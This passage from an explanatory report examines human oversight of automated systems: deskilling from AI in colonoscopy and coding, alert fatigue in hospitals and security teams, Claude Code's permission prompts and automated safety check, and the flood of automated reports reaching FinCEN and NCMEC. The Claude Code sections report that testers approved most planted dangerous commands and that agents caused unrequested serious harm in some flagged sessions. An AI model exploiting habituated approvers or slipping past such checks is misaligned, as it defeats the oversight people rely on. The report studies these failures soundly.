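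The study was observational and compared two periods, between which other things also changed. The later patients were younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. A drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients may have differed in other ways and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. That omission matters because the doctors seem to have been busier in the second period, which had 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Extra work could have lowered detection without any loss of skill.

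Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise a growth. They may have looked less carefully on days when the AI was off. The result is the same for the patient, but a change in attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

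| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on, but afterwards they did no better or worse than before.

The Norwegian researchers planned the comparison in advance, which makes it more trustworthy than one based on old records. But they did not randomise the order of the periods either, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which are probably the easiest to miss. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of skill to a small gain. Deskilling among experts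 remains a reasonable worry, but the two studies together are not good proof of it.

There is better evidence that AI helps while it is on, though results vary. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a larger gain, from 46.6 to 59.1 per cent. A trial period at Zhou's own hospital found no benefit. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre imagined someone asking why lost skill matters if AI finds more cancer. It matters to a hospital that wants its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because they need that skill to do so.

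### Do learners gain it in the first place?

Experiments with learners are easier to run, and several have randomly assigned access to AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 mostly junior software engineers learning Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Everyone completed two coding tasks, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz without AI.

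The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company that published the research. The gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the higher score, though some reports describe it as a 17 per cent fall. It was widest on debugging questions, which test the ability to see that code is wrong and why, as a person supervising a coding agent has to do. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

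How people used the assistant may also matter. InfoQ (2026) reported that engineers who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. But participants chose how to use it, and perhaps those who understood more to begin with asked better questions. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) rightly notes, the experiment establishes that access to AI lowered the average score, but the contrast between ways of using it is only descriptive.

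A larger trial, with about a thousand secondary-school students, found a similar pattern. The students practised mathematics, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered their scores by 17 per cent on a later exam taken without it. Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have thought the students with the chatbot were learning faster.

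The logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker solvers to begin with.

Some experiments find benefits rather than harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI learned about a quarter more in one session than students without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Some of the first gain may not be learning, since students with AI were also more likely to break the rules of the test. In another randomised trial, of 968 people, those who practised empathic conversation themselves while an AI assessed and guided them improved substantially.

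The difference may come from who does the work. In the conversation trial the learner practised and the AI commented, whereas a programmer with an assistant can get a finished answer without practising. This explanation is a guess. It fits most of the results, but the trials assigned people to tools and did not measure how they were thinking.

### When people do correct the machine

Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better than the physicians in the heart-sound trial. The hotline workers decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. Staff later discovered that a fault had caused the software to calculate some scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been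 and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Their decisions seem to have been right, because when social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the other cases in that range.

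The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Above a certain level of risk, the software labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. Workers investigated 66 per cent of cases with this label, and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. They resisted the error to some extent, but most of the affected families were still investigated.

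De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Workers heard the call and could open the original records, so they had correct information that the faulty score left out. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had only the recording, its picture and a few details about the patient. The type of output may also matter, since a score of 14 leaves a person something to decide and the word "abnormal" is already a complete answer.

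The Allegheny study is observational, and nobody varied these conditions to see which mattered. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. But the workers were making decisions about real children, which no laboratory can reproduce.

People working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that the combination did better on average than people alone. It tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. This may be because a person needs to be good at a task to know when to ignore advice about it. The pattern also fits the first block of the heart-sound trial, in which physicians working with an AI that was 90 per cent accurate scored 81 per cent.

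When the AI works, some of the gains are large. In a study of 357 patients reported by HealthDay (2026), family doctors detected 92.3 per cent of significant heart-valve disease with an AI stethoscope, compared with 46.2 per cent with an ordinary one. But even successful tools introduce some errors. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors graded deposits in neck arteries from written reports. AI help cut their most common mistake from 88 cases to 21, but it also changed 33 of their 800 readings from right to wrong, mostly where the report was ambiguous. A hospital might well accept these new errors in return for the benefits, but it should know about them.

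### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage goes further than individual mistakes, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper with no experiment of its own.

They argue that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is well written. Each shortcut, they say, is a missed chance to weigh evidence or practise the underlying task, so the user's skill and scepticism decline and shortcuts become harder to avoid.

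Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which later users will scrutinise even less.

The heart-sound trial supports only part of this. The AI's wrong answers changed what physicians decided, but their unaided accuracy held steady in the short run, over 40 recordings. Their confidence in their own ability fell, which could do harm later if it made them stop relying on that ability.

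Overseeing an agent does not always make people worse at it. In the coding study, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. Between rounds they saw how their earlier solutions had performed, and afterwards they aimed their checks better rather than checking more. Like Mackworth's volunteers, they may have benefited from learning what they had missed. They may also have realised that the experiment contained traps.

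The claim is more plausible over months or years, but less certain. The Polish results support it, but the Norwegian ones do not. The experiment with junior engineers supports it more firmly, although those engineers were using AI to do a task, not supervising it for an institution. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would answer that the user of an agent now has to do both. That is often true of programmers, but less true of a fraud investigator who receives alerts from a system that someone else runs. None of these studies tests the effect on training.

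The three authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for users to learn how they behave. The coding study offers some support for this reply. The share of silent defects that people fixed rose with programming skill, from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers, but people with more experience of AI agents fixed no more than anyone else.

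This favours one of the paper's remedies, which is for overseers to keep doing some of the underlying work without AI. The heart-sound trial weakens the case for another remedy, having people record their own view before they see the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues note that recording a view first might still help to preserve skill, though it would slow diagnosis.

Allegheny County would be a good place to test the long-term claim. The workers who overrode the faulty scores had all learned to read the records before there were scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well, but they could not tell from their data.

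## What happens when a monitoring system raises more alerts than staff can examine?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could open the records behind a doubtful score, but people who monitor hospital patients or computer networks often have to leave an alert unexamined because the next ones have already arrived. Few of these alerts point to real harm, and most of the work comes from false positives, which are alerts about something harmless.

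### A good detector with too many alerts

Imagine a system that screens a million events a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector flags 99 per cent of the harmful events and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest:

99% × 100 = 99 true alerts

1% × 999,900 = 9,999 false alerts

A detector can classify 99 per cent of events correctly and still raise alerts that are 99 per cent false. This happens when harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones, because even a small error rate then produces far more false alerts than true ones. In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that detects network intruders. He concluded that such software might need to flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000, which he thought might be unattainable.

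Ten analysts working seven hours each have 252,000 seconds between them, or about 25 seconds per alert. If a proper examination takes ten minutes, they can examine 420 alerts a day. A random selection of 420 would include about four of the 100 harmful events.

Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the detector to miss more harm. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented but plausible figures, assuming that a ten-minute examination always gives the right answer.

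| Harmless events flagged | Harmful events flagged | Total alerts | Time available per alert | Harmful events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10,098 | 25 seconds | 4 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,090 | 4 minutes | 35 |
| 0.01% | 70 | 170 | 25 minutes | 70 |
| 0.001% | 40 | 50 | 84 minutes | 40 |

The analysts find the most harm with a detector that misses 30 harmful events a day, because they can examine everything it flags. They could also keep a low threshold and examine the highest-scoring alerts first, so that the effective threshold is the score they reach by the end of the day. This works only if the alerts can wait and the scores put the worst cases near the top.

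Whoever sets the threshold makes the most important judgement, because analysts can dismiss an alert but can't review an event the system never shows them. In this example, flagging 90 harmful events instead of 70 means 45 more false alerts for each extra harmful event, or seven and a half hours of checking. Going from 90 to 99 means 1,000 more false alerts for each extra harmful event, or 167 hours. Seven and a half hours of checking is well worth it to prevent a death, but not to stop a nuisance email. Setting the threshold therefore means deciding how much harm to accept, although the institution may inherit a default setting that an engineer chose.

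### Alarms at the bedside

In 2010, the American press reported that a hospital patient had died after a monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Alarm fatigue, called alert fatigue outside hospitals, is when people stop responding to warnings because so many have been false or unimportant.

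Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six disturbances of heart rhythm, using all the available heart traces, blood pressure and oxygen readings, and medical records. They judged 88.8 per cent false. Even correct alarms often needed no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to treat. The researchers checked only alarms that had gone off, so their figures don't show how many emergencies the monitors missed.

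Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer had set the monitors to report atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, with a silent message. The hospital changed this to a beep, although some patients have the condition all the time. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm for atrial fibrillation only when it starts or stops. The hospital also lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 to 130 beats a minute. It reduced the noise from very short runs of ventricular tachycardia by replacing continual beeping with a single beep.

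Other hospitals have counted similar or larger numbers. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore averaged 350 alerts per bed per day over 12 days, and one of its units averaged 771. In a children's intensive care unit, staff logged 2,176 alarms in a week and classed 68 per cent as false. Staff had set off another 26 per cent while handling patients or equipment, and only 5.5 per cent led to a change in treatment.

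Answering alarms takes up about 35 per cent of an intensive care nurse's working time, according to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*. Frequent alarms also seem to slow nurses' responses. In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that the more alarms a nurse had recently heard that needed no action, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, and nurses who heard more alarms may have been slower because they had more to do.

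Deaths from neglected alarms are hard to count, but *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a US Food and Drug Administration figure of 237 between 2002 and 2004. The figure doesn't show how many patients the alarms saved, or how many of the 237 would have lived if the monitors had sounded fewer alarms.

The best-known attempt to cut alarms took place on a ward at Boston Medical Center. Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that new default settings had cut audible alarms there by 89 per cent. They found no harm from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac or respiratory arrest fell by half. The pilot is good evidence that a hospital can remove most of its audible alarms. It is weaker evidence that doing so saves lives, because it was short and had no control group, and arrests on a single ward are rare enough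 to halve by chance.

### Warnings about prescriptions

Electronic prescribing software may alert a doctor that a drug could interact badly with another, that the dose is too high or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Across the 23 studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of these overrides appropriate.

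These ranges are too wide for an average to be useful, and results from single hospitals are more informative. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2 per cent of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of cases, and doctors accepted about four-fifths of those recommendations.

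One combination of two blood-thinning drugs produced half of the hospital's alerts. According to the study, false positives arose partly because the software looked for interactions over too long a period, so it may have flagged patients who were only switching from one drug to the other. The software also ignored patient data, such as ECG measurements, that would have shown whether an alert was warranted. The doctors were probably right to override most of these alerts, but each one still interrupted them.

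A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason they gave, in 33 per cent of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended, and in another 27.1 per cent they said they would adjust the dose. If they did, the alert worked, even though the hospital's records count it as an override. But the stated reasons don't prove that they did, because a doctor in a hurry can pick whichever reason on the list sounds most acceptable.

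Some overrides are dangerous. The study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care between 2009 and 2011, after the practices had screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40 per cent of them. Researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Even in this group, they judged 68 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The sample provides little evidence about doctors who override less.

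### Security teams

Companies run software that monitors their networks for signs of a break-in, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. In 2013 thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. The company's software raised alerts about the thieves' malicious programs during the theft. Target later explained that its team had looked at the activity and decided that it needed no immediate follow-up. The team had judged the warning to be like the many others that came to nothing.

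There are few independent figures on how many security alerts go unexamined. Hospitals have let researchers record every alarm, but companies rarely show outsiders their security logs. Most published percentages come from surveys by firms that sell a remedy, so they are a poor guide to the size of the problem.

Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security staff for their 2022 paper *99% False Positives* and found that many of the alerts analysts called false were technically correct. The software had detected what its rule described, but the cause was legitimate, such as an administrator running an unusual program. These alerts resemble the ones in San Francisco for brief heart rhythms that were real but needed no treatment. Removing either kind of alert would require more information about the company or the patient, rather than a more accurate sensor.

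Automated triage is meant to supply this knowledge. In 2019 Wajih Ul Hassan and colleagues, from two American universities and the technology company NEC's research arm, tested a program called NoDoze on a network of 191 computers. NoDoze traces the chain of events behind each alert and scores how unusual that chain is for the organisation. The cut-off score is another threshold that someone has to set, but with a suitable one NoDoze removed 84 per cent of false alerts, which the researchers estimated would save more than 90 hours of investigation a week. They had staged the attacks themselves, and a real intruder could try to disguise an attack as ordinary activity.

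Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, thinks that repeatedly approving AI agents' actions affects people the same way hospital alarms do. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes him as saying that they will do "a good job" at first, then "an okay job" and soon a poor one. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that this business grows more slowly if a person has to approve every step. Brandwine offers no measurements, but Anthropic has published some from its own product.

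### Agents that ask permission

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, but they still seem to use their judgement more on a plan than on its individual steps. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that users make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it.

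An approval rate of 97 per cent is consistent with careful review, because most commands are safe. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

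Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

A person and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The result probably exaggerates how careless people are at work, since the testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose. But a lack of concern for someone else's computer would not easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, unless concern faded during the session.

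Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The agent now asks for help mainly when the check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. This spares users most of the requests, but Anthropic sets the threshold for everyone who keeps the default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version with two stages, a quick filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter had flagged. The second stage removed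 nearly all the false blocks but also let through more of the dangerous actions, the same trade-off that the security team faced in the worked example. Anthropic advises against using the check to replace careful human review of critical systems.

Before the default changed, many users had already stopped approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

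Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. This is plausible, especially since users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing information. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong, and people who dislike the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. The data measure how often users stepped in but not how often they should have. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way because a user can run the code to see whether it works, which a lawyer can't do with a contract.

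### When everyone manages agents

When one person supervises several agents, reading their output could take up much of that person's time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff outside technical jobs would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

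Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read a week of agent output, more than twice the number of hours in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) takes this figure from the same study, along with 12 hours for marketing staff and 43 for finance. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Staff don't need to read every line, but they do need some way of knowing which lines matter, and the agents give them little help. One engineer compared the agents to children who treat an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger as equally urgent.

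*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that managing agents accounted for 22 per cent of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, up from 10 per cent. This is a share of sessions, not of working hours. Some of the work goes into building other agents to sort the requests. Even so, an agent was waiting for a person during 80 per cent of the time in a session.

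All of these figures come from one company, Anthropic, which makes the product and benefits if customers accept less frequent approval. Its employees have unusual access to the technology, and one described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, so other workplaces may never have six agent hours for every human hour. But Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how much of its agents' output goes unread, so that finding is easier to trust than its comparison of the automated check with people.

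### Is it a mistake to ignore an alert?

Staff in all three settings learn from experience that most alerts need no action, so they start to ignore some. If one alert in 100 is real and each takes ten minutes to check, staff spend nearly 17 hours checking for each real case they find. Ignoring some alerts is then a sensible way to use limited time, particularly for a nurse who has to leave one patient to check on another.

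Ignoring most alerts is sensible only if people can tell which ones to ignore. An override rate of 90 per cent is good if the other 10 per cent contains all the real dangers, and bad if people choose at random. The useful measure is therefore how differently people respond to true and false alerts. The doctors did fairly well by that measure. They knew things about their patients that the software didn't, and pharmacists rarely wanted to change the doctors' decisions. Anthropic's testers did badly, since they approved 86 per cent of plainly dangerous commands. The San Francisco study did not record how nurses responded, so it cannot show whether they were ignoring the right alarms.

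The settings also differ in what happens if a person does nothing. An unanswered bedside alarm leaves the patient in danger, and an unread security alert leaves the intruder in the network. An agent waiting for permission does no harm, but its work stops. Ignoring a permission request is therefore the safe choice, and trouble comes from approving requests out of habit. Detectors usually raise alarms when something looks wrong, whereas an agent in manual mode asks permission for certain types of action regardless, so the share of requests that should be refused may be even smaller than the share of hospital alarms that are true.

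Security teams, unlike hospital staff monitoring patients, face opponents who can exploit alert fatigue. An attacker can set off harmless alerts so that staff miss a real one. Intruders may also learn to imitate a kind of alert that the team safely ignored last year.

Making alerts harder to ignore also has risks. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a warning about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. For half of the clinicians, the software came close to blocking the order. They dropped the second drug after 57 per cent of warnings, compared with 14 per cent in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the near-block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

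## What happens when automated reports reach authorities faster than they can read them?

Many countries require companies to report signs of crime to an authority, and software lets companies file enormous numbers of these reports. The authority still needs people to decide which ones to act on. A bank that reports too many payments burdens investigators who work for somebody else, unlike a hospital with oversensitive monitors, whose own nurses can complain until someone changes the settings.

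### Why senders report too much

Suppose a bank is unsure whether a payment is criminal. Let p be the chance that it is, c the bank's cost of reporting it, and F the average cost to the bank of staying silent about a real crime. The bank saves money by reporting whenever:

pF > c

But the public also has to pay someone to read the report. If reading costs r and a report of a real crime is worth B, the report is worth sending only when:

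pB > c + r

Suppose, using invented figures, that a report costs $200 to write and $300 to read, that failing to report a real crime costs the bank $200,000, and that a report of a real crime is worth $25,000 to the public. The bank will report any payment with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being criminal, although only reports on payments above 1 in 50 are worth the $500 they cost to write and read. The bank has no reason to hold back the reports between those thresholds, because it doesn't pay for the reading.

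The economist Előd Takáts made a similar argument in a 2011 paper about banks that "cry wolf". If banks reported every transaction, investigators would know no more about which ones matter than if banks reported none. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

American law, by contrast, encourages more reporting. It protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file and punishes them for failing to file. Penalties came to more than $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports. Nearly all of the money came from one bank, TD, which had left most of its transactions unmonitored. Online platforms also have legal protection when they report child sexual abuse material, and they face fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure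 to report it.

Some software projects also encourage guessing, because they pay people for each real flaw they report and charge nothing for false reports, though nobody is fined for failing to report a flaw.

### From a bank's alert to an investigator

In the United States, several people can stop a suspicion about a payment from going further:

| Stage | Who decides | Decision right |
|---|---|---|
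| Monitoring | The bank's software, using thresholds the bank sets | Raise an alert or let the payment pass |
| Alert review | An analyst at the bank | Close the alert or open a case |
| Filing | The bank's compliance staff | File a suspicious activity report or not |
| Investigation | Agencies such as the FBI and the tax authority | Search for reports, then pursue them or leave them |
| Prosecution | A prosecutor | Bring charges or not |

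The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a report, so the customer cannot correct a mistake in it.

Software took over the first stage, and bank staff still reject most of what it flags. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for a 2018 study. In one year, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts, though several alerts can lead to the same report.

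FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. It also received 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anything. Spending twenty minutes on each suspicious activity report would take 1,000 full-time readers, and FinCEN has roughly 300 staff for all its work. The number of suspicious activity reports has grown by only about 4 per cent a year, and banks were filing more than FinCEN could read long before language models could write them.

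FinCEN counts searches of its database, not the share of reports that someone opens, so its counts don't show how many reports are used. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the typical bank received a response from law enforcement on 4 per cent of its reports. This figure probably understates use, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. In Europe, the police agency Europol estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006.

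A report that nobody reads on arrival may still be useful later. FinCEN recorded 63.9 million searches of its data in the 2025 fiscal year. Most came from agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, and some of those searches are probably automatic. The tax authority's criminal investigators searched the data in 94 per cent of their cases, but only 11.7 per cent of the investigations they opened started from a bank's report or a similar filing. Investigators seem to use the reports mainly to look up people they already suspect.

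Taken together, reports can also reveal patterns that no single report shows. FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* uses three years of filings to describe common signs of smuggling, such as payments along migration routes between people with no verifiable relationship.

Useless reports cause fewer problems in an archive than in an inbox, but they still take up banks' time and expose customers' finances to officials. Because federal law prohibited cannabis businesses, banks have filed reports even on those that state law allows. About 80 per cent of these reports merely note that the customer sells cannabis, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

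Regulators have begun to change banks' incentives. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking agencies told banks that they need not report a customer just for making transactions close to the $10,000 limit. They also confirmed that banks need not record why they decided against filing a report. Many banks had done so to satisfy inspectors, which could make not filing almost as much work as filing. FinCEN's latest annual counts end in September 2025, so they don't show whether the guidance reduced filing. *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, but that figure doesn't show whether the reports improved.

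The European Union has concentrated on the quality of reports. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which began work in Frankfurt in July 2025, must design a common format for them. From July 2027, new rules will also require national authorities to give banks regular feedback on their reports. A bank that never learns which reports were useful can't improve its threshold, so feedback may do more good than the common format.

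Automation has given investigators who already have a suspect more evidence to judge. It is less clear that automation has helped them choose whom to suspect. FinCEN's survey of its users found 91 per cent approval, but many users did not respond, so the survey doesn't settle the question.

### Reports that look alike

American companies that discover child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, which the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. They don't have to search for it, but many do, often by hash matching. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and the company compares each upload's hash with those of known abuse images.

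NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, more than three-quarters of them from five companies. NCMEC escalated about 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. The total is a poor measure of abuse. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began letting platforms combine reports about the same viral file. Reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158 per cent in 2025, after a new law made such reports compulsory.

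In the United States, most reports go to regional police task forces. About 1.9 million of the 2025 reports pointed to a particular state. If the country's 61 task forces had shared them equally, each would have received about 85 a day. An officer can investigate a report, pass it to local police or close it.

More officers would help, but they would still struggle to choose between reports. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, which summarises a 2024 study based on 66 interviews, describes two reports that each concern one person uploading one known image. One leads nowhere and the other uncovers a child whom the uploader is still abusing, but an officer couldn't have known from the reports which to pursue. The interviews can't show how often this happens, though officers consistently called it a problem.

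Part of the explanation is that hash matching identifies the file very reliably, but the officer needs to know about the person who uploaded it. Platforms often leave out details that would help, such as an internet address, a location or a link to an earlier report. More than 10 per cent of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened.

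In *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, who worked on the Stanford study, imagine a detective's morning. The detective spends half an hour on a disturbing video before noticing that the username is almost the same as one in a report already sent to another force. The detective spends another 15 minutes closing three reports about a well-known meme that people post as a bad joke, although sharing it is illegal. Platforms can tick a box to mark a likely meme so that police can set the report aside, but many don't.

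AI companies have added a new kind of report. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI. Amazon's reports contained nothing police could act on. Even without them, the number rose about sixfold, and more than 182,000 reports involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, or who made or tried to make it. The rise in the total therefore exaggerated the growth in offending, though some of the increase was real. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved early in 2026.

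Automation has spared NCMEC's own analysts some work. Once they have labelled an image, software recognises later copies, so they can concentrate on new material. Fewer than half of the images companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unique, and images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files companies have sent. Detectives have gained less, because removing duplicate pictures doesn't show them which uploaders are dangerous.

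### When the law asks whether a person looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private files. It doesn't bind private companies, and police may repeat a search a company has already made, as long as they go no further. Courts therefore have to decide whether a company has searched a file when its software matched the file's hash but no employee opened the file.

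In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to known abuse images. Nobody at Google had opened his files, though employees had earlier viewed and classified images with the same hashes. A police officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states threw out Wilson's conviction, holding that the officer had violated the Fourth Amendment because he learned what the pictures showed, which was more than Google's report had told him. A California appeals court had already found no violation involving the same files in a separate case against Wilson.

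Two other federal appeals courts, in *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020), have allowed police to open matched files. They reasoned that a reliable match makes the contents practically certain, so opening the file reveals almost nothing new.

An earlier ruling, *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), treated NCMEC as part of the government, so the same limits apply to it. In practice, one employee's look at a file can change what everyone else may do:

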